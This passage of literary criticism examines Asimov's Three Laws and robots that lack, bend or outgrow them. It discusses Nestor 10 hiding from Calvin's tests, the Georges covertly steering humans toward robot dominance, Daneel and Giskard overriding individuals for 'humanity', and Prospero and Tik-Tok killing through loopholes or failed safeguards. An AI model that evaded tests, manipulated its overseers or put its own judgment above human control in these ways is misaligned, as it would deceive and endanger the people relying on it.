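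The weight drops, and no robot moves. When Calvin questions them, they all give nearly the same explanation. A robot that died on the way would not save the man and could not save anyone else later. One of them thought of this while they were talking the night before, but none can say which. If a rescue is impossible, sitting still does not allow any harm that the robot could have prevented, so the First Law does not require it to move, and the Third Law keeps it in its seat. Clarke takes this to be how Asimov's robots work in general, but he adds that the result also depends on how well the robot can analyse its situation.

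The plan with the cables had another flaw, which nobody in the story mentions. Black had ordered Nestor 10 to lose itself, and if 62 robots had run at the cables, it could have stayed lost only by running too. The Second Law outranks the Third, so by the strict ranking it should have joined them. Calvin's prediction that it would stay put holds only if Black's order was too weak or too vague to cover running to its own destruction, yet Bogert has said that nobody could have given a stronger one. Calvin might therefore have learned nothing from the experiment even if the robots had never spoken to each other.

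She now wants the robots kept apart, but Kallner says he has nowhere to put them. She demands that he destroy all 63 and threatens to make the affair public, and he threatens her with prison. Then Black reports fresh scratches on the lock of the robots' compartment, made from the inside. Calvin thinks Nestor 10 may try to seize the ship.

Calvin finds the answer when she stops looking for a difference in the First Law. Normal Nestors can detect radiation but cannot tell one kind from another. The altered ones leave the factory with the same limitation, but the staff at Hyper Base then teach them physics, and Nestor 10 has already been taught. Bogert tells each robot privately that gamma rays will lie between it and a person in danger, that they would destroy it at once, and that it may as well stay where it is. The staff then keep the robots from talking to one another. Calvin herself sits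 in the chair as the person in danger, and the radiation in front of the cells is actually harmless infrared.

A normal robot mistakes the radiation for gamma rays and concludes that it would be destroyed before reaching Calvin. As with the cables, the First Law does not require it to act, and the Third Law keeps it seated. Nestor 10 recognises infrared and knows it is safe. Its First Law does not oblige it to save her, but it still has to do what the others do. It assumes that they will see the path is clear and run, so it gets up and takes two steps. Then it remembers that they can't tell infrared from gamma rays and stops, but Calvin is already pointing at it.

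Nestor 10 could imitate any reaction it could predict, but this time it predicted wrongly because it assumed the other robots had the same training. Calvin blames vanity, saying that Nestor 10 wanted to believe robots know more than people and disliked remembering that people had taught it. She may be right, but the robot was also in a closed cell with a fraction of a second to act, and an ordinary mistake would explain the result equally well.

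The experiment detects a robot's knowledge of physics, not the missing half of its First Law. Two other altered Nestors had just arrived and had not yet been taught physics, so if one of them had been hiding in the ship, it would have sat still with the rest. Two of the leading roboticists of the age therefore never find a behavioural test for the altered law itself. Their failure casts doubt on Gerrigel's confidence that a robot without the First Law would reveal itself in fifteen minutes.

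Bogert's briefing also raises the question of whether the base needed to modify its robots. He tells 62 normal robots that a gamma field would destroy them before they could save anyone, and they agree to sit still. The base had been losing robots in just this way, in fields strong enough to destroy them before they reached the technician. The staff had argued that the man was in no danger, which a robot could always doubt, but they do not seem to have argued that a robot could not save him anyway. That argument would not have worked in the weakest fields, where robots did reach the technician and interrupt the work, but it might have prevented the loss of expensive robots without any change to their brains.

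### What was left of the First Law

Calvin orders Nestor 10 to come to her. As it approaches a step at a time, it says in fragments that it has been told to be lost and must not disobey, that it is powerful and intelligent, and that a mere master, weak and slow, has found it. It puts an arm on her shoulder and presses her to the floor. Black floods the room with gamma rays for five seconds, too briefly to harm her, and the robot collapses.

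When asked whether she is hurt, Calvin says that Nestor 10 did not exactly attack her but was trying to, and that "what was left of the First Law was still holding him back." She has some evidence for this, since the robot kept stopping on its way to her and was strong enough to kill her with one blow. But Black acted at what he calls the last second, so nobody knows how much longer the law would have restrained the robot.

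Even on her reading, the part of the First Law that the factory left in had weakened. Knocking a woman to the ground is an action, and "No robot may harm a human being" ought to have ruled it out as firmly as the full First Law does. In "Runaround", no combination of the other laws could beat the First Law's potential. At Hyper Base, an order and a grievance come close to doing so. Kallner had treated the two halves of the First Law as separate, so that deleting one would leave the other unchanged. The ending suggests that they were connected and that deleting one weakened the other. Bogert might have expected this, since his calculations showed a less stable brain.

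Nestor 10's dialogue shows that Calvin is right about its resentment. It is less clear that the missing clause of the First Law caused it. Nestor 10 learned advanced physics from people who found it irritating, one of whom screamed at it to get lost, and no normal Nestor in the story is treated this way. A normal robot might have come to resent this too, but the full First Law would have kept it harmless. Nine other altered robots had worked at the base for up to nine months without incident, which supports Bogert's view. But one dangerous robot out of twelve in nine months is much more than the "very small chance" he reported.

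During a quarrel, Bogert asks how a robot could take offence at obscenities when the factory had put none into its vocabulary. "Original impressionment is not everything," Calvin tells him, because robots can learn. Nestor 10 could judge an insult from the tone of voice and from when it had heard such words before. She makes the point only about swearing, but it applies much more widely. Sixty-two robots with unaltered laws ran to save a man in one experiment and sat still in the next, because another robot had given them an argument overnight. The First Law was still intact in all 62 brains. The factory had fixed the law that they must not let a human come to harm, but their actions also depended on their beliefs about when a rescue is possible, which it had not fixed.

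Calvin sees the danger and complains of "sixty-two normal robots that are being subjected to an unbalanced environment". She wants to destroy them along with the altered ones, but the cargo ship takes the normal robots on to their destination, with an official story to explain the delay. Kallner agrees to destroy the remaining altered Nestors. He says the base will manage with normal robots "or, if necessary, do without". He had earlier told Calvin that the only alternative to altering the First Law was having no robots, which he could not accept.

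### Whether Calvin's claim in "Evidence" still stands

Three years later in the stories' calendar, Calvin tells Quinn that nobody can construct a positronic brain without the Three Laws. She then quotes the laws word for word from the *Handbook of Robotics*, including the First Law's inaction clause. If she means the laws exactly as she quotes them, her claim is false, and she knows it, because a robot built without that clause once knocked her to the floor.

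She may be keeping a secret, since Kallner had threatened to imprison her if she revealed it. But in the same story, when Lanning complains that she is being too frank with Quinn, she answers "I won't lie for you". Perhaps she means instead that every brain must contain the Three Laws in some form. This fits Bogert's statement that the equations have solutions for a weakened First Law but none if it is missing. It also fits her remarks in "Escape!", which begins as she returns from Hyper Base. In that story, she tells a meeting that includes Bogert that the First Law "can never be broken".

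The order in which Asimov wrote the stories probably explains more than any of this. "Evidence" came out six months before "Little Lost Robot", so he wrote Calvin's claim before he had thought of the Nestors. He kept the claim when he collected both stories in *I, Robot*.

The claim still holds if it means only that every brain has the laws in some form, but that is a much weaker guarantee. A brain's First Law might contain only the ban on harming people, which would still let a robot kill someone in stages. The test that Calvin offers Quinn also becomes weaker. If a man who might be a robot stood by while somebody drowned, she could no longer be sure that he was human, because an altered Nestor could do the same. A punch, which is what the heckler asks Byerley for, would remain better evidence, since even the Nestors' law forbids robots to hit people.

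### Elvex

In *Robot Dreams*, which Asimov (1986) wrote nearly forty years later, Calvin confronts a brain whose designer left the wording of the laws unchanged. He wrote the story for a collection of the same title, which prints it directly after "Little Lost Robot", according to Fandom's *Robot Dreams*. Kirkus Reviews' *Robot Dreams*, a review from the time, ranked the older story among the best about Calvin and dismissed the new one as "anachronistic and ephemeral". The new story is slighter, but it describes a more serious threat to the laws.

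Linda Rash, a new robopsychologist at U.S. Robots, has designed a brain using fractal geometry, the mathematics of patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales. She hoped the added complexity would make it more like a human brain. She consulted nobody because she was afraid of being stopped. "You certainly would have been," says Calvin, now an old woman. The robot, LVX-1 or Elvex, is ten days old when it says it has been dreaming.

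Elvex has had much the same dream every night. Robots work in mines and factories, under the sea and in space. They are all weary and bowed down, and Elvex wants them to rest. The dream has no First or Second Law, and its Third Law requires only that a robot protect its own existence, without the clause that makes it give way to the other two.

Elvex does nothing wrong while awake. It falls silent when Calvin orders it to, knows the dream is not reality, and answers every question, even when the answer counts against it, so an examiner who watched only its behaviour would pass it. But Calvin concludes that robot brains have an unconscious layer beneath their known pathways, and that the Three Laws do not necessarily control it. She believes this is true of all robots and that Rash's design merely revealed it.

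Calvin reaches this conclusion quickly, from a single brain of a kind nobody had built before. The new geometry could have created the layer instead of revealing it. Rash had also taught Elvex about the work robots do and given it a vocabulary that included the word "dream". To show that the layer was already there, Calvin would have to find signs of it in an ordinary robot, and nobody in the story looks for any.

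If Calvin is right, the laws' inseparability from the brain gives much less protection than it seemed to. Even if nobody can build a working brain without the laws, they may govern only part of what goes on in it. The Nestors' designers knew which clause they had left out, but a layer outside the laws could have gone unnoticed, and Calvin worries about what it might then have done as robots grew more complex.

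Rash's achievement is also hard to reconcile with Gerrigel's estimate that even a minor new model would take a whole research staff up to a year. She made a radically new brain without asking anyone, at the only company that was supposed to be making positronic brains.

Calvin has an electron gun in her pocket. Rash pleads that Elvex is important for research, and Calvin says its fate depends on how dangerous it is. She asks whether any human beings appeared in the dream. Elvex says that one man appeared and said, "Let my people go!", meaning the robots. Calvin asks who the man was.

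When Elvex says, "I was the man," Susan Calvin shoots it without giving a reason. But a robot that believed it was a man might also believe that the First Law protected it and that other robots had to obey it.

Rash keeps her job. Before the shooting, Calvin had decided that the company would keep building fractal brains, under careful control, and that Rash would work on them with colleagues. At Hyper Base, Calvin had wanted to destroy 62 normal robots because they had spent a few days near an altered one.

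## Robots that keep the laws and still harm people

U.S. Robots had to shorten the First Law to get robots that would leave people in danger. In some of Asimov's other stories, robots have the complete laws and still harm people or prepare to. To apply the First Law, a robot must have some idea of what its actions will lead to, recognise human beings, and choose what to do when it cannot protect everybody.

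### Poisoned milk and empty warships

In *The Naked Sun* (1957), the sequel to *The Caves of Steel*, Elijah Baley and R. Daneel Olivaw investigate a murder on Solaria, a planet with twenty thousand people and about ten thousand robots per person. Somebody has clubbed the scientist Rikaine Delmarre to death, and the weapon is missing. A robot was in the room, but it cannot testify because seeing a man killed wrecked its brain. The Solarians assume that no robot had any part in the crime.

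Baley puts an imaginary case to Jothan Leebig, the planet's leading roboticist:

1. A man tells a robot to add some liquid to a glass of milk. He says that the liquid is harmless and that he will throw the milk away afterwards.
2. He orders the robot to forget what it has done.
3. He tells a second robot, which has never seen the liquid, to serve the milk to a guest.
4. The guest drinks it and dies.

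Both robots have obeyed orders, and neither had any reason to think that the First Law applied. Baley concludes that the law really forbids a robot to do anything that "to its knowledge" would injure a human being, and that people usually leave out those three words when they quote it. As Clarke recounts, Baley accuses the roboticists of a fraud on mankind for the omission.

Somebody on Solaria has already used robots in this way. The head of security barely survived a poisoned drink, and a robot handed a boy a poisoned arrow, which the boy shot at Baley. The weapon that killed Delmarre was a robot's arm. Leebig had given the robot detachable limbs and arranged for it to hand one to Delmarre's wife, Gladia, at the height of a quarrel. The robot knew it was handing over an arm, but it did not know what would follow. When she struck Delmarre, the First Law destroyed the robot's brain, but by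 then the robot could not help him.

The robots here lacked knowledge that a stricter law would not have supplied. If the First Law banned every act that in fact leads to harm, no robot could be sure of obeying it, and one that insisted on being sure could never serve anyone a glass of milk. A servant as cautious as the normal robots at Hyper Base would have to test every drink in the house. Solaria's servants don't, because nobody has given them a reason to think of poison, and the First Law makes a robot extremely careful, but only about dangers it has thought of.

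Some precautions would make such crimes harder. A robot could refuse orders to forget, for instance, or ask what was in the glass. But a criminal can divide the job among more robots, until none of them knows enough to be suspicious. A robot may also not know its own strength. In "Lenny", a story that Clarke discusses, an accident in production leaves a robot with a very limited mind. It breaks a man's threatening arm by brushing it aside, because it doesn't know that bones can break.

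Leebig also plans to build uncrewed warships with positronic brains that still have the First Law built in. Such a ship would assume that other ships were also uncrewed, so it could fire on them without conflict with the First Law, as long as nobody told it that they had crews.

An enemy captain could radio Leebig's ship that there were people aboard his own, so Leebig would presumably have to make it ignore such messages. A year later, in *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn*, Asimov described a robot from Sirius that ignores a man who tries to tell it what its work may do to the people of the Solar System. A household robot might learn from one poisoning to be wary of the next, but the makers of these machines have prevented them from learning.

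Leebig dies before he can build his ships. He poisons himself when Daneel comes to arrest him, because he cannot bear to be near another human being and does not know that Daneel is a robot.

### Which human being to obey

In "Feminine Intuition" (1969), a robot works out which stars probably have habitable planets. The scientist escorting it tells the company that there was a witness, but soon afterwards a meteorite kills him and destroys the robot. His colleagues question every scientist and technician the robot had met. Susan Calvin, now nearly eighty, realises that the witness was a truck driver. The others had overlooked him, but she reminds them that the First Law protects any human being, and that to a robot "all men are truly equal".

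"... That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) is about robots that rank people. It is set more than a century after Calvin's death. Earth bans robots, the Moon is about to, and the government has given U.S. Robots two years to close down. Keith Harriman, the director of research, agrees with critics of robots that the Second Law does not specify whose orders count. Experts gave the orders in space, but on Earth a robot would get them from children, criminals and well-meaning people who do not understand what they are asking for.

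Harriman's team therefore designed the JG series, or "Georges", to weigh traits such as each person's age, intelligence, social position and sense of responsibility. The first models took so long over these judgments that they were almost paralysed. The latest, George Ten, starts by obeying everyone and gradually learns whom to prefer. Harriman says the change does not affect the Third Law, and affects the First Law only when every available action will hurt somebody. In such cases, older robots protected the larger number of people, so they would let a gifted young artist come to harm rather than five elderly people "of no particular worth".

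The public will not accept robots that rank people, so Harriman asks George Ten to find another way to save the company. George Ten asks for the help of the previous model, George Nine, because it has noticed that it finds its own ideas hard to give up. With the company saved, the two robots sit in storage and whisper to each other, a syllable at a time, for a month. Their reasoning goes like this:

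1. To know whom to obey, a robot must define "human being".
2. Appearance cannot settle the matter, since two people who look alike may differ in intelligence, maturity or goodwill.
3. The Second Law must therefore mean that a robot should obey whoever is most fit "by mind, character, and knowledge".
4. Of all the reasoning individuals George Nine has met, the fittest is George Ten, and George Ten finds the same of George Nine.
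5. Both are therefore human beings within the meaning of the laws.
6. When their interests conflict with those of other human beings, theirs come first.

The mistake comes between the third step and the fifth. Harriman wanted a standard for choosing among human beings, but the Georges use it to decide who is human. Meeting the standard does not make a robot human, just as being clever enough to win a school prize does not make an adult a pupil.

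The definition of "human being" failed to exclude robots, even though the designers had included a test that should have done so. George Nine's brain has a criterion for telling metal from flesh, but its "urgent need to disregard shape and form" when judging people is stronger. Harriman had considered how his change would affect each of the Three Laws, but apparently not how it would affect "human being," the term they all share.

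The Georges consider people human beings, but "of lesser account", and will still obey and protect them when this does not conflict with robots' interests. An observer would therefore have trouble noticing anything wrong until such a conflict arose. By the end of the story the Georges have hurt nobody, but they have secretly shaped their advice to Harriman so that robots like themselves will one day dominate. In a note to the story in *The Complete Robot*, Asimov says it is clearly a "Robot-as-Menace" story, even though he keeps strictly to the Three Laws.

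George Nine was also supposed to be a check on George Ten. It was new to the argument, but Harriman's team had built the same standard of judgment into both brains. George Nine could therefore catch a mistake in George Ten's reasoning, but was unlikely to catch a fault in the standard they shared.

### Robot animals without the laws

The Georges saved the company by proposing robots that people would not see as rivals. A robot dog that talked would still seem like a competitor, so the brain had to be simpler. George Ten saw a difficulty, because most of a positronic brain's complexity comes from the Three Laws. George Nine answered at once that a simpler brain could not hold them in full.

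George Ten then asked when each law might be unnecessary. George Nine said that a robot could do without the Third Law if it was never in danger or was cheap to replace. It could do without the Second if it responded automatically to a few stimuli, so that nobody had to give it orders. It added in a low whisper that a robot could do without the First if those fixed responses never endangered a human being. A brain of this kind might weigh as little as a milligram.

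Harriman demonstrates the result to a government official, Gunnar Eisenmuth. A robot bird about five inches long flies around a garden, catches fifty fruit flies and compresses them into a pellet. It catches no other species.

The bird contradicts Calvin's claim in "Evidence" that nobody can construct a positronic brain without the laws. Harriman insists that the bird is a real robot with a real positronic brain, and the company developed it in less than two years while short of money and staff. Calvin may have meant only brains intelligent enough to take orders, but then positronic brains as such do not depend on the laws, and designers include them because of what an intelligent robot might do. George Ten's remark about complexity also suggests this. The Georges treat the laws as the brain's bulkiest component, whereas Gerrigel describes them as the foundation of its design.

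The bird has no laws, but it may still be the safest robot in the story. Its designers left out the abilities that would make it dangerous, which is the approach to safety Kletz recommended. An inspector could list everything the bird does, which nobody could do for George Ten. But somebody still has to judge correctly that the bird's few responses are harmless wherever it flies. Eisenmuth asks what removing the flies will do to the ecology, and Harriman answers that if flies run short, the bird does nothing.

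Harriman hopes that people who get used to robot birds and bees will eventually accept humanlike robots again. The Georges want this too, for reasons they have not told him.

### An accent as proof of humanity

In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Gladia returns to Solaria, where she was born, two centuries after the Delmarre case. Its people seem to have left, and robots have destroyed earlier visitors' ships. She lands with a trader called D.G. and two robots, Daneel and Giskard. A humanlike robot that oversees an estate attacks D.G. and overpowers Daneel. It stops only because Giskard, which can read and influence minds, secretly shuts it down.

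Daneel works out how a robot with the First Law could harm people. The Solarians had given the overseer a definition of "human being" that covered only people who spoke with a Solarian accent. Gladia had the accent, but D.G. did not. According to Fandom's *Robots and Empire*, D.G. considers the definition highly dangerous for the Solarians themselves, since a small slip might get one of them attacked. The definition would also exclude their babies, and a good mimic from another planet might pass as human.

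The definition failed here, as it did with the Georges, but they had reasoned their way to a conclusion that Harriman never intended, whereas the overseer applied its definition exactly as its makers wished. Its makers did not have to change the First Law or develop a new theory of the brain to have robots that would kill strangers.

Sometimes an owner can get a robot to harm a person by telling it that the person is not human. In *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn*, the Sirians have bred themselves to be uniformly tall. One of them convinces a robot that a much shorter man, Bigman Jones, is not human, and the robot almost kills him.

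### A law above the First

The encounter on Solaria leads Daneel and Giskard to reflect, in a passage that Clarke quotes, that the laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". They decide that narrow definitions would lead to "measureless destruction", and they define human beings as all members of the species *Homo sapiens*. If people can modify the laws in this way, perhaps robots can too, but the robot that begins to say so seizes up in the middle of the word "modify".

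Daneel eventually states a new law, under which a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. Since lower numbers take priority, it becomes the Zeroth Law. The First Law now protects an individual only when doing so does not conflict with protecting humanity.

No engineer put the Zeroth Law into Daneel's brain, but it has some basis in the First Law. The First Law's ban on injuring people conflicts with its ban on allowing harm through inaction when acting will hurt one person and doing nothing will hurt several. Asimov's robots had long resolved such conflicts by comparing how many people would be hurt. In "The Tercentenary Incident" (1976), a man who suspects a robot of murdering the president argues that killing one person might be permissible if it saved three billion.

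A roboticist in *Robots and Empire* calls humanity an abstraction and asks whether Daneel can point to it or see an injury to it. The robots later answer that a telepath can detect the hum of Earth's whole population thinking, and could imagine the same for the Galaxy. This answer is weak because detecting that hum would not tell a robot which policies would be good for the population over the next thousand years.

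The robots soon have to make such a judgment, when two men from the planet Aurora plan to make Earth radioactive. EBSCO describes a race to prevent a nuclear disaster that could derail humanity's expansion, but Giskard only partly prevents it. It stops the man who wants quick results and lets the other start a process that will take about a century and a half. Giskard lets billions of people lose their home because it predicts that they will have time to leave and that losing Earth will push them to settle the Galaxy.

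Giskard cannot be certain that the forecast is right, and under the First Law this uncertainty destroys its brain. But the law does not stop the process on Earth, just as it did not save Delmarre.

The failure was in the order of priority. Under the original laws, a person could trust a robot not to hurt them knowingly, whatever it believed about history. The Zeroth Law makes that person's safety depend on what the robot thinks is good for everyone, and even well-meaning robots may disagree widely about that. Harriman recalls that the giant Machines that once ran the world's economy concluded that depending on them was bad for mankind, and shut themselves down. Daneel secretly guides humanity for thousands of years. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel admits that the Zeroth Law was the answer in theory, but that in practice "we could never decide".

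### Whether any rule could fix its own terms

More careful wording would close some of the loopholes in these stories. An honest manufacturer would not define human beings by their accent. The Georges could not have reached their conclusion if a rule that no robot is human had outranked their need to disregard shape.

The new rule contains the word "robot", which also needs a definition. Clarke mentions people with artificial limbs, pacemakers and other devices, and asks whether the line between human and robot would gradually blur. He tries to repair the laws by extending them. His extended set includes a law that stops a robot from acting unless the laws govern its actions, and another that forbids it to help build robots that lack them. He concludes that even this longer set would not always produce the right behaviour, and that some weaknesses are probably inherent in any set of laws.

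His reason is that the meaning of a term depends partly on the context in which someone reads it, so a robot has to use judgment to apply any law. Adding definitions does not remove this need, because a dictionary explains words with other words and is useless to a reader who hasn't learned some of them in another way. At some point a robot must connect "human being" to what it sees and hears, and it cannot get that connection from another sentence in the law.

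Because the laws are mathematics rather than sentences in a positronic brain, designers could build in the connection between the term "human" and what the robot senses. This is a good defence of Asimov's laws, but the built-in connection can still be wrong. The Solarians built one in, and their overseer had no doubt about who was human. If designers let the robot learn instead, as Harriman did, it can deal with cases they never imagined, but it can also learn something they would have forbidden. Neither method helps with the poisoned milk, because designers cannot tell a robot what will be in a glass years later.

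The laws still guarantee that a robot will not do anything it believes would harm someone it believes is human, unless it has come to rank something else above avoiding that harm. Solarians could not simply order a robot to commit murder, and Leebig needed considerable ingenuity to get around this.

If the laws really were inseparable from the brain, a bad definition might be as well. Clarke worries that values built into robots would be scattered throughout the system, making them hard for a later society with different values to replace. If the Solarians had built their accent into the basic theory of the brain, they might have needed a new theory to remove it.

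## Robots without the laws in later fiction

Asimov himself wrote a few short stories in which robots ignore the Three Laws. In "Sally", cars with positronic brains can kill people. The story has little in common with his other robot stories except the term "positronic brain", and Asimov doesn't explain how the cars come to lack the laws.

Later writers offered explanations for robots without the laws, and they borrowed different amounts of Asimov's premise that the laws are inseparable from the positronic brain. That premise combines two claims: nobody can build such a brain without the laws, and no such brain can run without them. A writer can keep both claims, one of them, or only the word "positronic".

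### The gravitonic brain

*Isaac Asimov's Caliban* (1993), by Roger MacBride Allen, appeared with Asimov's "imprimatur", according to Publishers Weekly, and Asimov had approved the outline before he died in 1992. The novel is set about a century after *Robots and Empire* on Inferno, one of fifty planets whose people, the Spacers, leave nearly all their work to robots. Inferno's climate is failing because the engineers who made the planet habitable declared the job finished too early. Its government has had to ask the Settlers for help, though they distrust robots. The Settlers' ancestors stayed on Earth when the Spacers' ancestors left.

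According to the TV Tropes page on *Isaac Asimov's Caliban*, a standard brain in the novel has the laws built into its hardware. As in Gerrigel's argument, anyone who wanted a positronic brain with different laws would have to throw away centuries of work and reinvent the field. But a roboticist on Inferno has invented the gravitonic brain, in which laws are ordinary software. It comes blank, and a programmer can give it the Three Laws, some other set, or none.

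So Gerrigel could be right about every positronic brain and the public would still lose its protection. Something similar happened in photography. When cameras used film, most people had to take it to a shop to be developed, and the staff could report evidence of a crime. Digital cameras ended that check without anyone having to defeat it, because their pictures didn't need developing.

The reviewer smcleish (2002) considers this background the novel's major flaw. Computer designers separate hardware from software, smcleish argues, so the roboticists could have moved the laws into software or altered the positronic hardware, and either would have been easier than starting over with a new technology. This objection would be good if the laws were a component of the brain, but Gerrigel says they are assumptions in the theory of its circuits, so there may be no component to move. Still, smcleish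 is right that Allen asserts this without showing it, as Asimov had.

Gerrigel also thought that nobody would care to build a brain without the laws, but Allen invents someone who does, Fredda Leving, one of Inferno's leading roboticists. She wakes one day to find her robot unavailable, realises that she doesn't know how to dress herself, and starts to notice how people on her planet use robots. She knows a woman who keeps one robot solely to brush her teeth, and has seen capable robots standing underwater to hold a sailing boat's anchor line. The laws also prevent robots from helping Spacers with some work. The police fly their own patrol cars because a robot pilot would refuse to fly as dangerously as a chase requires. Leving wants new laws because the old ones work too well, a motive unrelated to war or idle curiosity.

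### The New Laws

The gravitonic brain lets Leving try out a set of laws that she had already worked out on paper:

1. A robot may not injure a human being.
2. It must cooperate with human beings, unless this would break the First Law.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless this would break the First Law.
4. It may do anything it likes that the other three laws allow.

Fredda Leving wants robots to be people's partners instead of their slaves. Her First Law has no inaction clause, like Nestor 10's, so these robots don't have to watch over people to keep them safe. They can also refuse an order to destroy themselves, since their Third Law no longer ranks below the Second. This matters on Inferno, where gangs of Settlers destroy robots for sport and their favorite method is to talk a robot into killing itself.

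The Fourth Law is the strangest of the four because it only gives permission, whereas each law in "Runaround" pushes the robot towards or away from something. A robot with no likes would have no use for that permission. Leving must therefore assume that a brain clever enough to cooperate will also have wishes of its own, and Allen writes the robots as if she were right. In the sequel, *Isaac Asimov's Inferno*, a team of these robots works on repairing the planet, and one resents the idea of settling for 99.5% efficiency.

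New Law robots can lie freely, whereas ordinary robots lie only under strong pressure from the First or Second Law. TV Tropes points out that this difference could come from the New Laws or from the more flexible gravitonic brain. Every comparison between the two kinds of robot has this problem, because Leving changed the brain and the laws together. To tell which mattered, she would have to put the original Three Laws into a gravitonic brain and observe the robot.

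The third novel, *Isaac Asimov's Utopia* (1996), shows what the New First Law permits. Prospero, the leader of the New Law robots, despises human beings. It kidnaps Simcor Beddle, who leads a far-right movement, and leaves him where the government is about to bring down a comet to make a new sea. If Beddle tries to leave, he will set off a booby trap. Prospero reasons that Beddle's own action will then have killed him, and that if he stays, the people who aimed the comet will have killed him.

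Prospero intends the death from the beginning, unlike Calvin's robot, which had to change its mind after releasing the weight. Prospero's plan complies with the First Law only if the law treats the last person to act as the one who causes the injury. A court would not accept that defense from a man who tied someone to a railway line and blamed the train driver. A better definition of "injure" might have stopped Prospero without restoring the inaction clause.

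The wording of the ransom note reveals Prospero's involvement. It says that Beddle "will die", not that anyone will kill him, and Caliban recognises this as the phrasing of a robot that cannot kill directly. But no New Law protects robots from each other, and Prospero shoots Beddle's robots in the back of the head. He later kills New Law robots in the same way.

### Caliban and Ariel

Caliban has a gravitonic brain with no laws. Leving's laboratory built it for a short experiment and gave it a power cell that lasts only a few days. Caliban first wakes with its fist raised, standing over Leving, who is unconscious in a pool of blood. It has no memories. A built-in database supplies the ideas of "woman", "young" and "blood", but not who she is or what is wrong with her. Caliban kneels, touches the blood, and checks between finger and thumb that it is sticky. It doesn't want to stand in blood,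 so it walks out into the city.

The Science Fiction Review's *Isaac Asimov's Caliban by Roger MacBride Allen* remarks that an ordinary robot would have sent for help at once. In the same chapter of the novel, a small maintenance robot finds Leving and calls the medical robots. It can't bear to do nothing, but treating a head injury would risk further harm. This conflict wrecks its brain while Donald, a police robot, is questioning it. Donald feels the same conflict but survives because Leving had adjusted the strength of its laws for police work.

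At this point Caliban is indifferent to Leving, with no wish to harm her and no reason to help her. Allen adds that Caliban senses that it lacks some deep-rooted response it ought to have. This is odd, because its brain has never had one. People born without a sense of smell usually find out from other people, and Caliban has met nobody. The database might have told it, but Allen seems to have included the line mainly for readers who know the First Law.

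Some Settlers who destroy robots for fun order Caliban to kill itself. It has no Second Law to make it obey and no First Law to stop it fighting back, and it injures several of them as it escapes. After that, Caliban follows only orders that it can see some purpose in.

Everyone who knows what Caliban is expects it to become a murderer. Caliban answers that people know it has no laws, so if it killed someone without a very good reason, the police would probably hunt it down and shoot it. But this is only a reason to avoid getting caught. A robot that relied on it alone would be safe to be around only while people were watching, and might well kill if it were sure of escaping.

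The actual attacker is Ariel, another gravitonic robot without laws. Ariel learned the Three Laws for an experiment, so it knows what they require but isn't bound by them. This is roughly the situation that Alvar Kresh, the sheriff investigating the attack, had described when he asked sarcastically whether the laboratory just handed such robots a sheet of paper with the laws on it and hoped they would read it. The laboratory had also tested its lawless robot by the usual procedure, which relies on strict orders that a robot without the Second Law can ignore.

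Donald works out that Ariel doesn't have the Three Laws and has Kresh bring a training blaster, which fires a realistic but harmless beam. Kresh then appears to shoot someone in front of Ariel. An ordinary robot would have jumped in front of the gun before he squeezed the trigger, but Ariel protects itself. Nestor 10 could copy the other robots without risk to pass a similar test, whereas Ariel thought that copying an ordinary robot would get it shot.

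The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes Caliban as having complete free will and developing its own sense of ethics. The sequels partly support this. In *Isaac Asimov's Utopia*, Caliban objects when Prospero sends a tenth of the New Law robots to a site a few kilometres from the edge of the comet's expected crater. At the climax, it can save only one of two characters it considers evil, and it chooses the one who has not shown a willingness to kill his own kind, which fear of the police would not explain. But Caliban also helps Prospero try to blackmail the planet's governor into freeing the New Law robots, so its ethics allow crime in a good cause.

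Caliban is free of the Three Laws, but someone may still have imposed a goal on the robot. According to TV Tropes, a single overriding objective drives Caliban, although Caliban doesn't know it.

Caliban and Ariel have the same type of brain and neither has the laws, but only Ariel attacks someone without provocation. In Allen's world, removing the laws does not determine how a robot will behave. The novel is a detective story, so Allen needed an innocent suspect as well as a culprit, and there would be no mystery if every lawless robot were a killer.

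### A robot that loses the laws

Lodovik Trema, a robot in Greg Bear's *Foundation and Chaos* (1998), starts out with the Three Laws. Bear wrote the novel for a trilogy authorised by Asimov's estate. Trema serves R. Daneel Olivaw, who has been secretly steering humanity for twenty thousand years. Radiation from an exploding star damages Trema's positronic brain, and a rogue program simulating the French writer Voltaire also enters it. Trema's mind survives, but the laws no longer bind it.

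In Bear's story, Trema's finished brain runs without the laws, though they could still have been needed to build it. Trema goes on working after losing the First Law, a possibility that George Weston ruled out in "Robbie".

Whether this is believable depends on where in the brain the laws are. A stroke can take away someone's speech and leave most of their other abilities, because speech depends heavily on particular parts of the brain. If the laws also depend on particular parts of a positronic brain, a burst of radiation might happen to destroy those parts and spare the rest. But Gerrigel says the whole brain revolves around the laws, so damage that removed them should ruin much else too. The intruding program is a more plausible cause than the radiation, because only the program could alter the brain selectively.

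Once free of the laws, Trema comes to think that human beings should choose their own future. This brings it into conflict with Daneel, who obeys one law more than Asimov's ordinary robots and has been holding back humanity's intellectual growth until the species matures. The duty to protect people and humanity justified such interference, and Trema lost that duty along with the ban on harming them.

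Trema's example doesn't show that a mind without laws would tend to respect freedom. Trema had worked under the laws and may have kept habits and opinions from that time, much as people who leave a religion often keep its morals. Bear has argued that the Zeroth Law requires robots to have the equivalent of a conscience, because they must interpret circumstances to apply it. Such a conscience could outlast the law. The historical Voltaire also spent much of his life attacking censorship and the power of the Church, so Trema's new enthusiasm for liberty might partly be Voltaire's.

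### Tik-Tok's "asimov circuits"

John Sladek parodied Asimov's robot stories in "Broot Force" (1972), whose robots find loopholes in their laws, usually with bloody results. In his novel *Tik-Tok* (1983), robots are supposed to have "asimov circuits" that keep them obedient and harmless, but Tik-Tok, the household robot who narrates the book, finds that it can do as it pleases. It murders people for amusement, including small children, grows rich partly by privatising health care, and becomes Vice President of the United States.

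According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Tik-Tok's circuits have failed. If so, they were an added safeguard, because Tik-Tok loses its restraint but keeps its intelligence. Nothing about its work as a servant would have alerted its owners. It even seems to benefit from the change, since it also discovers a talent for art.

Tik-Tok instead decides that the circuits are a collective delusion, something like a religion, that people have tricked robots into believing. A robot that is certain it can't hurt anyone never tries, so it never finds out whether it can.

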